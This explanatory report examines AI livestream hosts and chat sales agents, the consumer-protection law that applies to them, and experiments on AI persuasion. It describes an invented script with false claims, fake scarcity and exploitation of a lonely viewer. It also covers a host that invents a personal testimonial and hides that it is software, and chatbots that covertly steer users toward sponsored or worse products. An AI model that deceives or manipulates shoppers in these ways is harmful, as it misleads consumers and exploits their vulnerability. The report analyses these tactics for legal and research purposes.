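# Persuasive AI sales agents and the limits of deceptive advertising law

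## AI sellers, livestream shopping and three kinds of legal rule

Livestream commerce is selling through live video. A host shows goods on camera and answers some of the questions and comments viewers type, and viewers can buy through a link without leaving the stream. The format took hold in China over the past decade and has become one of the country's main retail channels. In recent years many Chinese sellers have replaced human hosts with AI hosts, which are generated, human-looking presenters that sell on live or recorded video. Chinese sources call them digital humans. The broader term "AI sales agent" covers any AI system that talks with a shopper to make a sale, with or without a face.

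Consumer law has long dealt with sellers who lie, but much of what helps a livestream host sell has little to do with stating facts about goods. Hosts keep people company, tease the regulars, flatter, hurry shoppers, and choose which of a product's qualities to emphasize. Human salespeople have always done this within the limits of their time and patience, while software can do it at any hour for a great many shoppers at once. The United States, the European Union and China differ in how far rules written mainly against false statements cover this kind of persuasion.

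### Who takes part in a sale

*연출·기획까지...中 라이브 커머스 '전문직' 진화, 청년 일자리로* (2026), a Korean-language report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes the teams behind shopping livestreams. Xiong Weilin, who runs a livestream company in Hangzhou, China, thinks that anyone who sees a stream as just one person talking does not know the work. Xiong explains that a broadcast needs a director to manage its course, a planner for the marketing strategy, a camera crew, data analysts, advertising specialists and operations staff. After a stream, Ge Xinrui, a marketer, goes through the traffic data to find which moments caught viewers' attention and led to purchases. So even when the host is human, a team uses sales data to adjust the sales talk.

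Several businesses may stand behind that team. The brand, or whichever merchant holds the stock, supplies the goods. A room operator registers an account with a platform, opens a "room" there and runs the stream. Brand and operator are often the same company. Zhang (2026), in *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector*, cites a figure from the research centre of China's market regulator that merchants' own channels bring in more than half of the sector's sales. A brand can also use an outside host who has a following. One such host, Li Jiaqi, has sold billions of dollars' worth of beauty products to more than 100 million followers (AsiaOne, *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping*, 2026). An agency, which the trade calls a multi-channel network, may recruit, train and manage the host and plan the shows. The platform,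 such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) or Kuaishou, hosts the room and connects the seller with viewers, who watch, comment and pay.

China's Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Livestream E-Commerce (*直播电商监督管理办法*, State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) took effect on 1 February 2026. Article 2 defines four parties besides the buyer and the merchant: the platform, the room operator, the agency, and the "marketing staff" who promote goods to the public. Marketing staff must be natural persons, so an AI host has no legal role of its own. Article 37 treats the AI host as generated images or video and holds the operator who manages or uses them responsible for any breach of the law. Article 2 does not separately define the company that makes the tool and supplies the host's face and voice. Replacing a human host with an AI one therefore removes a person who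 might have been held responsible and adds a supplier whose legal position is less clear.

### How large the market is

Retail sales through livestreams in China passed 1 trillion yuan, roughly 147 billion dollars, in the first half of 2026, up 6.5 percent from a year earlier, according to Wang Quanzhong (2026), who directs trade statistics at the National Bureau of Statistics. The bureau's *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods in the First Half of 2026* (2026) puts all online retail sales of goods and services in the same period at 10.07 trillion yuan, so livestreams accounted for about a tenth.

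Other estimates are much higher. Huld, in *Selling Through Livestreams in China?*, cites a white paper by the market regulator and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that puts the sector's gross merchandise volume, the total value of goods sold, above 5 trillion yuan in 2025, nearly a third of online retail. That share is at least consistent with the Commerce Ministry's total of 15.97 trillion yuan for all online retail that year, which Wang Ke reports in *我国网络消费延续向好向新态势*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Live-Stream Commerce Surpasses 6 Trillion Yuan* (2026) gives a still higher figure, citing a report that a unit of the state news agency published jointly with Meione, a Shanghai agency with its own stake in the trade.

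Doubling the bureau's figure to cover a full year still gives only about two-fifths of the white paper's. Part of the difference probably comes from what the compilers count. Gross merchandise volume usually includes every order placed, even those later cancelled or returned, while a retail sales figure is meant to count what people ended up buying. Returns alone would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap, so the compilers may also disagree about which sales count as livestream sales. The growth rates differ too. The bureau reports 6.5 percent for early 2026, the Commerce Ministry 11.3 percent for 2025, and the Meione report 20 percent.

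The bureau's number is the safer estimate of scale, and it still implies a trade of around 2 trillion yuan a year. The white paper and the Meione report both put the audience at 660 million people, close to half of China's population. Xinhua reports that livestream sales in Hangzhou alone rose from about 10 billion yuan in 2016 to 400 billion in 2025, and that more than 1.2 million people there work in the industry.

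### Host, chat agent and recorded advertisement

Sellers put AI in front of shoppers in three main ways, which differ in who hears the words and in when somebody settles them.

A live AI host speaks to the whole room at once. Much of its appeal to sellers is low cost. Sixth Tone's *How AI Hosts Flooded China's Livestream Platforms* reported that in 2024 a seller could buy a generated presenter for a few thousand yuan and avoid paying for a studio, sound engineers and make-up artists. JD.com, the retailer that founded the "618" shopping festival, counted more than 5,000 brands with AI-hosted streams during the June 2024 event. In January 2026, Zhang described AI as widely used in merchants' own rooms, with hosts that run around the clock.

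A chat or voice sales agent talks with one shopper at a time, in a message window on a shop's website or over the phone, and nobody else hears the conversation. Two people who ask about the same product may get different answers, and each answer can draw on what that shopper said earlier.

A recorded advertisement with a generated speaker may look exactly like a clip from a live stream, but the speaker cannot reply to viewers. The seller finalizes the script before publication, so a lawyer or regulator can read it once and know what every viewer heard.

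One seller can use an advertisement to draw people to a livestream, an AI host to sell the product there, and a chat agent to write to those who left without buying. These roles can overlap, since an AI host that answers comments is also doing a sales agent's work, but the differences still have legal consequences. China's State Administration for Market Regulation defines livestream commerce as selling by video or audio livestream, which on its face excludes a private chat with a bot. Platforms must keep the replay and the viewers' interactions for at least three years after a sale, so an investigator can check what the host said. If a seller records or edits part of a stream and publishes the clip elsewhere to promote the goods, the clip ordinarily counts as commercial advertising and falls under the Advertising Law.

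### Who enforces the law, and what kinds of rule they have

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. National authorities in the European Union enforce the laws that implement the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD). China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) jointly issued the livestream measures and share their enforcement.

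The most familiar rules that these authorities apply forbid deception. A seller may not mislead shoppers about something that matters to their decision, whether through a false statement, an omission or the overall impression of the pitch. This can include facts beyond the goods themselves. Article 34 of the Chinese measures covers performance and quality, but also the seller's identity and the product's sales, user opinions, honours and qualifications. To apply such a rule, an authority compares the claim with the facts.

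Disclosure rules require sellers to state certain information, and a seller breaks them by staying silent. The usual example is an influencer's duty to mark a post as paid. Under the Chinese measures, an operator who uses an AI host must keep reminding viewers that AI generated the figure on screen. Every operator must also keep on display the name, address and contact details of the business that actually sells the goods, or a link to them. Such duties are fairly easy to check, because an inspector only has to look for the notice. But a properly labelled AI host can still make any claim or appeal that the other rules allow.

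Rules against improper pressure deal with how the seller treats the buyer. A door-to-door salesman might refuse to leave an old man's kitchen until the man signs for a vacuum cleaner. Even if everything the salesman said about the machine was true and the paperwork was in order, most people would hesitate to call the purchase a free choice. All selling involves some pressure, so the law has to decide when pressure becomes improper. To do that, an authority needs to know something about the buyer, and often about what the seller knew of the buyer. American and European lawyers use different names and tests for improper pressure.

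### A sample script

An invented sales script gives these rules something to work on. Late at night an AI host is selling a cream for sore knees on a livestream. One viewer has come back on several evenings and has mentioned in the comments that she lives alone. In the course of the stream the AI host delivers six lines:

1. "It rebuilds cartilage in two weeks."
2. "I use it every morning and my knees stopped aching."
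3. "Only nine jars left."
4. "You deserve to feel young again."
5. "If we don't sell out tonight, my family loses the farm."
6. "You told me you live alone. I'm here every night, and I'd miss you."

The cream does not rebuild cartilage. The host is software and has never used any cream. Thousands of jars remain in the warehouse, and there is no family and no farm. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 therefore contain falsehoods, though about different things. Line 1 misdescribes what the cream does. Line 2 also suggests that the cream works, but by describing an experience nobody had. Line 3 misstates the stock. The falsehood in line 5 has the least to do with the product. A viewer who believes it and buys does so out of pity for people who do not exist, but she gets the same jar at the same price as she would if the farm were real.

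Line 4 contains nothing that anyone could check, although somebody with sore knees may well hear a promise in it.

Line 6 does not mention the cream, so it makes no claim about the product. Its first sentence is true, because the viewer did say so, and the AI host is there every night, which few human hosts could manage. It is doubtful that "I'd miss you" can be true or false of a generated presenter. In the middle of a sale, the line offers company to a viewer who has let slip that she may lack it. None of the six lines discloses that the host is generated.

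The last line also depends on the technology more than the others do. Lines 1 to 5 would work unchanged in a recorded advertisement that a million people watch. Line 6 needs a system that has processed what one viewer wrote, and if a chat agent sent her the same words, only she would read them.

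## How AI hosts and sales agents are made and used

Most sellers rent an AI host from a platform or software company rather than build one, and someone with no technical training can put it on air through a series of menus. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu's HuiBosheng AI Live Platform Generates Super-Human Scripts and Real-Time Interaction*, by engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu, describes the steps on a platform that serves more than 20,000 live rooms a day. At each step, a person or software determines part of what viewers will see and hear, so a regulator who wants to know who made a claim has to examine each step.

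### Face and voice

The merchant picks a presenter from a library of more than 7,800 ready-made figures, or uploads a five-minute video of a real person to get a private one. Filming takes only one camera, according to New Lines Magazine's *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*. For the voice, the merchant chooses from 3,200 stock voices or records a short clip, from which Baidu makes a private voice model within three days. If a shop assistant makes both recordings, a presenter with her face and voice can sell while she is off work.

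Copying a celebrity takes more material. SAYS's *These AI Avatars Made RM32.8 Million In A Single Stream* reports that Baidu trained the avatars of Luo Yonghao, a phone-company founder turned livestreamer, and his co-host on five years of their streams. Cheaper tools can generate a presenter without copying a real person. 程 (2026), in *AI网红翻车，到底谁在说“亲测有效”*, uploaded three or four photographs of a restaurant and a script. About twelve minutes later, the tool returned a 15-second clip in which a generated visitor praised the place, sat down and ate. 程 saw no obvious flaw in the visitor's lips or movements.

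The software makes a figure talk by turning text into speech and then redrawing the mouth, frame by frame, to match the sound. LiveTalking, a free open-source program, offers several models for this. It plays stock footage of the host during silences and can break off a sentence when something more urgent comes up. Because the picture follows the sound, whoever supplies the text or audio controls what the face appears to say, and the person who lent the face may have no part in it.

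### Who writes the pitch

Much of what an AI host says is a sales pitch prepared in advance. In the manual for its livestream tool, Wondershare, a Chinese software company, advises sellers to load a script of 5,000 to 50,000 characters. It suggests repeated rounds of small talk, company history, product description, special offers and closing lines. Sellers can write the script themselves or have a language model draft it from a form with fields for the product's name, its selling points and any current promotion. Only the name is required. Sellers can edit the draft, but if a seller enters only "knee cream" and uses the draft unchanged, every claim about the cream comes from the language model.

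Baidu's system extracts selling points, likely buyers and uses from the product's pictures and text. The merchant either picks a script style or writes a brief of at least 400 words, and the model then writes a script in the manner of a chosen influencer. Baidu trained the model on livestream sales talk, then on examples labelled by experts, and then on feedback meant to favour scripts with high conversion, the share of viewers who buy. Baidu's engineers report that generated scripts convert 14 percent better than hand-written ones.

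AI hosts can produce so much sales talk that it is hard to check. In June 2025, Luo's avatar and its co-host delivered 97,000 words of product description in a stream of more than six hours, according to Baidu figures reported in TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025). Checking every claim would have meant reading a text as long as a book.

*Click-to-Ask* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that drafts copy for human hosts. Its prompts instruct the language model to use scenes from life and emotional cues to produce warm, nostalgic stories. A second step then looks for prohibited terms on a list drawn from TikTok's guidelines and rewrites or deletes them, which cut the average number in a draft from 4.36 to 0.36. This improves compliance, but a filter for prohibited terms would find little to remove in "Only nine jars left". It would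 probably also pass the story of the family farm, which is similar to the stories the drafting prompts are meant to produce.

### Replies to viewers

The simplest AI hosts answer from a list of prepared replies. With Wondershare's tool, the seller writes a rule that pairs keywords with up to five replies. When a viewer's comment contains one of the keywords, the host speaks one of the replies, chosen in order or at random, and can add the viewer's nickname. The software determines when the host replies, using wording the seller has already approved.

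Newer hosts use a language model to write their replies to comments. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes in unusual detail one that Chen's company, ModelsLive, built for Chinese beauty sales. One channel reads out a pitch of 180 to 240 characters for each product. When a comment arrives, a second channel interrupts in the same voice to answer it, and the pitch then resumes at the sentence where it stopped.

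The system first sorts a viewer's comment into one of four types, and Chen trained the model to use a different tactic for each. The model answers questions with product advice, doubts with sympathy and a rebuttal, praise with a recommendation to the whole audience, and attacks with a joke. The system looks up the matching product record and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes six candidate replies, a scoring function marks down those that stray from the product or repeat earlier lines, and the host speaks the highest-scoring one. The whole process took about 1.6 seconds on a powerful graphics processor and about ten seconds on the cheaper one that Chen used for live broadcasts.

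The product records list ingredients, suitable skin types and approved talking points for twelve skincare products, and are meant to keep the replies accurate. With the records in the prompt, 86 percent of replies contained no factual claim from outside the catalogue, compared with 43 percent without them. Even with the records, about one reply in seven included a claim that the merchant had not supplied.

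One reply that Chen presents as a success went well beyond the records. When a viewer with dry skin asked for a face cream, the host recommended one by name and said she had dry, sensitive skin herself. She added that her boyfriend had found her face rough when he kissed her and had bought her the cream, and that their relationship had improved since. Chen says this is how skilled human hosts make a recommendation sound like a friend's advice.

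The model, not a person, made up the boyfriend for one viewer at the moment she asked. Chen's training examples had taught it to give personal testimony, and the facts about the cream came from the records. An authority that had to prove a particular person knew the claim was false would have trouble finding one. A rule based only on the words viewers heard, or one that makes the room operator responsible for whatever the host says, avoids this problem.

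| Part of the stream | Source of the words | When the words are settled |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared pitch | The seller, or a language model whose draft the seller accepts | Before the stream |
| Keyword replies | The seller; software picks the moment | Before the stream |
| Composed replies | A language model, working from the comment and a product record | During the stream |
| Operator's interjections | A person speaking or typing through the host | During the stream |

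In the knee-cream script, only line 6 would have to be a composed reply. The seller had a chance to read the other five.

### What the human operator controls

An operator can usually interrupt the AI host's script. With Wondershare's tool, the operator presses a button and talks into a microphone, and the host's lips follow the operator's voice. When the operator releases the button, the host returns to the script. The operator can also type lines for the host to say. Viewers may therefore hear both a person and a machine speak through the same host, with no way of telling which is which. Before the stream, the operator also ticks or clears a box to choose whether the video carries an AI label.

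Baidu has also automated part of the director's job. A control agent that learns by trial and error tracks the number of viewers, their comments and the product being shown. It chooses an action, such as inviting comments, pushing for sales or moving to another product. Its rewards are orders, growth in comments and watch time. The engineers list no penalty for returned goods or complaints.

Developers differ on how much of the hosting to leave to a person. Yu and colleagues keep a person on camera, who clicks on a viewer's question and gets a suggested answer. Chen has run the AI host Ottilie in English on the streaming site Twitch with no human operator. Chen also blocked words that made Ottilie sound like software, such as "model" and "input". Chen writes that the audience knows Ottilie is an AI product, although Ottilie never says so.

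Douyin's 2023 guidelines required a human to supervise any AI livestream, Sixth Tone reported, and the platform has since banned livestreams that are entirely AI-generated. JD.com, by contrast, has given merchants its AI hosts for free since December 2025, according to AsiaOne.

### What it costs and what it sells

People in the trade told the finance channel of China's state broadcaster in September 2026 that a system selling around the clock costs 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a month (新浪财经, *AI数字人主播月成本仅3000元AI把短剧成本打下来了*, 2026). That is about 4 yuan an hour at most. Baidu estimates that a livestream room with human staff costs around 50,000 yuan a month, according to an undated notice on the website of uSmart, a Hong Kong broker. JD.com claims that AI hosts cut the cost of running a stream by 80 to 90 percent. Most of these figures come from companies that sell or promote the technology, but they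 imply savings of roughly the same size.

The price gap is even wider for recorded clips. 程, a reporter, paid less than 10 yuan for a 15-second restaurant clip, while agencies quoted about 1,500 yuan to send a human presenter to film on the spot. 吴 (2026), in *AI数字人“亲测有效”？*, describes a similar test with an app that charges 48 yuan a week. The app turned a photograph of some fruit into an eight-second sales clip within minutes and, on request, just as quickly generated a uniformed medical worker selling a medicated plaster. Famous generated presenters can be expensive, however. In August 2026, the going rate for a 60-second advertisement with the heroine of an AI-made short drama was 258,000 yuan.

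Companies like to quote sales figures from celebrity avatars. *Digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (Fan, 2025) reports that in April 2024 an avatar of Liu Qiangdong, the founder of JD.com, drew more than 20 million views in its first hour and sold 50 million yuan of goods over the whole stream. Luo's avatar appeared on Baidu's shopping platform on 15 June 2025, where it drew more than 13 million views and took orders worth over 55 million yuan (about 7.7 million dollars). In some categories, including electronics and food, it outsold the stream Luo had hosted there in person a month earlier. Luo wrote afterwards that the effect "has scared me".

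That comparison favours the avatar because the June stream took place in the season of the 618 shopping festival, and the first full broadcast by a top influencer's avatar was news. Luo and Liu also had audiences before their avatars appeared, so their results are weak evidence of how an unknown host would perform.

Baidu once tested an unknown AI host selling smartwatches in a newly opened room. In 33 hours on air it sold 13,000 yuan of watches, just under 400 yuan an hour, and cost less than 100 yuan an hour, excluding the watches themselves. Luo's avatar took roughly 9 million yuan an hour, more than 20,000 times as much. The test is undated and used earlier technology, but complaints from 2024 are consistent with its result. Merchants and shoppers told Xinhua that AI hosts were too standardized and sometimes made no sense, and Sixth Tone reported that they struggled with specific questions.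 Some people in the trade remain doubtful about AI hosts. Lu Lin, a host at a Shanghai agency, told Reuters that AI will give a shopper a clothing size from her height and weight, while a human host uses the question to build trust.

Averages seem to be better evidence, but they come from vendors. World Internet Conference (2025) credits Baidu's technology with a 31 percent rise in conversion but does not say what it was compared with. CIW's *China's livestream boom just went fully digital* reports a 62 percent rise in average sales for merchants using Baidu's AI hosts. A shop could get that 62 percent rise with a poor host by streaming for twenty-four hours instead of four. Neither figure shows what a typical merchant earns, how many buyers return the goods, or how many sellers tried an AI host and gave up. Chen, whose system beat several leading language models in the judges' ratings, says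 its effect on actual sales has not been measured.

### Beyond the shopping livestream

Short recorded clips have spread fast because they are cheap to make, and some use old sales tricks. In October 2026 Douyin acted against a network of accounts that used an AI character called Xiaohai to sell goods through hardship stories, according to 新京报's *抖音：利用“小海”AI形象卖惨带货相关账号及内容已被处置* (2026). The invented farm in line 5 is the same device. Later that month, in a notice about marketing accounts that abuse AI, Douyin announced that it had taken action against 1.135 million videos and 507,000 accounts in about a month. The totals may include accounts that broke other rules. Douyin's local-services arm now also treats using a generated figure in place of a real customer as a violation, according to 紫牛新闻's *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范* (2026). TikTok has offered advertisers generated presenters since 2024.

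On Twitch, Ottilie promotes ModelsLive's own conversational AI instead of face cream, to viewers who came for entertainment. Chen found that an ordinary sales line sounded like an advertisement there, so Ottilie never names the product and calls it her colleague. She promotes it through jokes about office life. A viewer could listen for some time before noticing that anything was for sale.

Many AI sales agents do not appear as a person on screen. In 2024, Amazon introduced Rufus, an assistant in its app that answers questions about products. A shopper who asks such an assistant which cream is best for sore knees gets an answer from a company that earns money if she buys. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, a general chatbot, labelled and set apart from the answers. If a company let payment shape the answers themselves, users would see no line between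 advertising and advice. AI voice agents can also make sales calls by phone. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that calls in AI-generated voices fall under the existing limits on robocalls, which generally require the consent of the person called.

### How software differs from a human seller

The most obvious difference between AI and human hosts is that AI hosts can keep streaming while human hosts rest. The beauty host Li Jiaqi does not believe AI can replace people like him, but he can imagine an AI version of himself keeping viewers company overnight while he rests. Such company is part of the attraction for the viewer in the knee-cream script.

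Chat agents can also hold many conversations at once, as many as the seller is willing to pay for. A livestream host can't, because it has one voice. Chen limits Ottilie to one reply per viewer every 30 seconds and keeps at most three replies waiting, so in a busy room many comments would go unanswered.

An AI sales agent can adapt its reply to the shopper, and how it does so depends on its training. When a viewer objected that a serum was expensive and that a similar one cost half as much, Ottilie replied that a bad product might damage her skin and have to be replaced anyway. Grok-4.20, a general-purpose model given the same product information and sales persona, agreed that many luxury products are not proportionally better. Chen grants that Grok's answer was honest but counts it as a failure because it did not overcome the viewer's doubts. Human salespeople also learn to overcome such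 doubts, but each has to learn individually, and some refuse to do it.

Memory is more limited than line 6 suggests. Yu and colleagues store a running record of the current stream, and Chen tracks the session and recent replies. Neither describes keeping a file on each viewer between sessions. Such a file would not be hard to add, since it only has to store comments with an account name. A chat agent linked to a customer's account could also draw on past messages and orders.

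Sales teams have long tested their wording, and marketers still study traffic data after a stream to do so. Baidu's system tests continuously, collecting viewers' reactions and purchases during live streams and using them to retune the models. To separate a line's effect from everything else happening in the stream, the engineers use uplift modelling, which estimates how many extra orders the line produced. One version trains two models, one on cases with the line and one on cases without it, and subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's.

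The engineers do not report which lines performed best, and measuring how much wording affects buyers requires controlled experiments. But a system tuned on orders can adopt a pressure tactic without anyone choosing it. If lonely viewers buy more when the host says it would miss them, the system will tend to say so more often.

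## How far AI sales talk changes what people choose

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of a sales pitch from everything else that brings in orders, such as a shopping festival, a celebrity or twenty extra hours on air. The experimenter randomly chooses which shoppers get the pitch, so the groups differ in little else, and then compares what the groups buy.

An AI sales pitch can change purchases in three ways, which reports of "higher sales" often combine. It can move a buyer from one product to another, sell something to a person who would otherwise have bought nothing, or get a buyer to spend more. If a woman comes in for one knee cream and leaves with another brand at the same price, the second brand gains a customer, but the shop still sells one jar. So far, experimenters have found much larger effects on switching than on extra sales or higher spending.

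### Switching between products

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report two experiments from January and February 2026 with 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States. They recruited the readers through Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants, and registered their predictions in advance. Each reader chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between 3 and 10 dollars, to receive after the study.

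The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, without telling readers. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, and readers would pick one about 20 percent of the time without any influence. A persuasion rate (the share of shoppers who choose a promoted product) well above 20 percent thus reflects influence, regardless of readers' tastes.

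One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked with a chatbot that fetched five books per query, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a strip users could swipe through. The chatbot's model was also chosen at random from five leading ones, three American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b).

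| Group | What readers met | Persuasion rate | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search page with unlabelled sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Chatbot with instructions to talk readers into sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, plus a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
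| Subtle persuasion | The same as chat persuasion, plus instructions to hide the aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first, on the search page or in the chat, had little effect on how often people chose them. That rate jumped only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, with no significant difference between the five models. The labels and the warning lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its aim, the rate fell by about 20 points but stayed far above the rate in either group without persuasion.

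The researchers measured detection by asking readers afterwards whether the system had pushed any books and, if so, which ones. Accuracy is the share of the books a reader named that were sponsored, and readers who noticed nothing scored zero. Most of the low scores come from those zeros. In the chat persuasion group, only 22.3 percent of readers noticed any bias, but about 80 percent of the books those readers named were sponsored.

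Each reader could then keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were within the range of chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since readers who had merely given in would have taken the dollar more often. A simpler explanation is that readers persuaded by the chatbot probably ended up with a book about as suitable as the one they would have chosen alone, because the sponsored book was picked at random from the results of their own query. Roughly two-thirds of readers also preferred a dollar to a book, when the average price in the catalogue was 7.40 dollars, which suggests that few of them cared much which book they had.

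The researchers then told readers the purpose of the study and which titles were sponsored, and offered the choice again. Most readers stood by their choice, but in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The share fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement group and hardly changed in the search group.

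### How the chatbots steered readers

Salvi and colleagues classified the chatbots' descriptions of books by eleven tactics, six that talk a book up and five that talk a book down. They had three newer language models label the 1,207 persuasive conversations, counted a tactic only where all three agreed, and checked a sample against human judgments.

Chatbots in the chat persuasion group used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored books. They tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often and added flattering claims that nobody could check against the catalogue 43 points more often. Plainly false claims were rare, with a gap of only 3 points. The chatbots attached caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. On average, they wrote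 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

Criticizing the alternatives was more strongly associated with success than praise was. Other tactics being equal, a chatbot that put caveats on every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was 20.9 points more likely to succeed than one that treated both alike. The corresponding figure was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for appeals to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used more of them with readers who were easy to persuade.

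This pattern is awkward for rules against deception. A sales agent for the knee cream could warn that a rival's cream feels greasy, which may well be true, and then describe its own product at length. An authority that checked each statement against the facts would find little to object to.

### Steering people to a worse product

None of the eBooks in the reading experiments was a wrong choice, so those experiments cannot show whether a chatbot can talk people into a product that leaves them worse off. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) built a task with a wrong answer. They ran it on Prolific in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, most of whom played investors.

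Each investor decided how much of 100 units of play money, convertible into pounds, to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund took 2 units from every deposit and 9 percent of the final value. The other took 6 units from every deposit and 3 percent of the final value. For a deposit of x units, the first fund pays out in proportion to (x − 2) × 0.91 and the second in proportion to (x − 6) × 0.97. The first fund is therefore better for deposits below about 66.7 units and the second for larger ones, however the index moves.

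Among investors who received no advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. Investors who received advice exchanged up to ten messages with an adviser assigned to promote one randomly chosen fund. The adviser was either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
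|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot could help investors a good deal or harm them by slightly more, depending on its instructions. When asked for the better fund and not told to promote one, the same model named it 99 percent of the time. The researchers gave it no sales techniques. Investors who talked to the bank's chatbot knew that another participant could earn a bonus from their decision, though not which fund would trigger it, and they followed the advice as readily as investors who had not been warned. Professional financial advisers, in a small extra group of 200 investors, narrowed the gap with the chatbot but did not close it.

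Under the study's payment formula, however, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than ten pence on average, while everyone received £2.50 for taking part.

People may follow AI advice about a whole portfolio only partway. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to spread a hypothetical balance across eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Four in five participants revised their choices, and those who did typically made about half of the suggested change. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. Participants could not talk with the AI, and everyone in a group got the same recommendation, so a sales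 agent that answers objections might persuade people more.

### Sales that would not have happened

The best evidence on whether AI increases sales comes from real shops, where people spend their own money and can leave without buying. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven randomized experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers there asked a question before buying. Two-thirds got a generative AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent because more people bought, while the amount each buyer spent hardly changed. Returns and customer ratings did not get worse.

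The researchers compared giving an answer with giving none, so part of the gain must come from having questions answered. They had no transcripts and could not separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. Other uses of AI on the platform had smaller effects. Better translation of search queries and fuller product descriptions raised sales by 2 to 3 percent, and the researchers detected no gain in one advertising task.

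*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a later trial of Javo, a sales agent that Tannenbaum's own company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations and now sells. Between May and September 2026, software randomly divided 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites into groups that saw no agent, Javo, or an agent running on GPT-5.2 in the same chat window. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with the shop's human staff.

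Revenue per visitor was 10 percent higher with Javo than with no agent, and the true figure probably lies between 5 and 15 percent. The share of visitors who ordered, booked or became a promising lead was 8 percent higher. Both averages include the 92 percent of visitors in the Javo group who never wrote to the agent. Returns and cancellations did not rise. Auditors found false scarcity and similar pressure in 0.01 percent of the messages they checked, because Javo's makers had trained and filtered it against such tactics. A version without this training scored 7.13 out of 10 with simulated customers, against 7.01 for Javo, so avoiding these tactics seems to have hurt its performance very little.

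Many of the 100 websites came from Tannenbaum's own network of clients and agencies, and shops that already want a sales agent may gain more from one than others would. Two of the results are also hard to reconcile. Sites earned 10 percent more per visitor with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9 percent more with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. If both figures hold, sites earned about 6 percent less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent, which would be strange because most visitors ignored the chat window. The evidence that Javo increased revenue is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the increase.

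Each of these trials tracked sales at only one shop or platform. A visitor who buys a sofa after talking to an agent might otherwise have bought one elsewhere, or a month later. The seller gains a sale either way, but none of the experiments measured whether shoppers bought more overall.

### AI sellers against human ones

In written chats, AI agents now sell about as well as ordinary sales staff. On the 20 websites with human staff, 11.26 percent of visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with the staff. Tannenbaum also summarizes a loan-renewal experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019. The chatbots matched proficient workers and were four times as effective as inexperienced ones, as long as customers did not learn at the start that they were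 talking to a machine.

AI livestream hosts raised sales less than human hosts did at a fashion retailer on Tmall, one of China's largest shopping sites. In *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first compared the retailer's sales of 328 products before and after it brought in AI hosts. AI hosts promoted 72 of the products, human hosts promoted 74, and 182 had no host. Human hosts raised sales significantly, while AI hosts did little better than no host at all, according to *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025), a summary from UBC, where one of the researchers works. The researchers did not assign products to hosts at random, so differences between the products may explain part of the gap. The result contrasts with the title of 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts*.

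They then ran a randomized experiment with an online grocer on the same site, adding features to a basic cartoon-like host to see which increased sales. More lifelike looks and voices helped somewhat. Answering viewers' questions in real time helped most, with 25 percent more items sold and 86 percent more revenue, and only the version that could do this sold as much as human hosts. This fits the early complaints that AI hosts struggled with specific questions. Hosts such as Ottilie, which compose their own replies, are closer to the version that answered questions.

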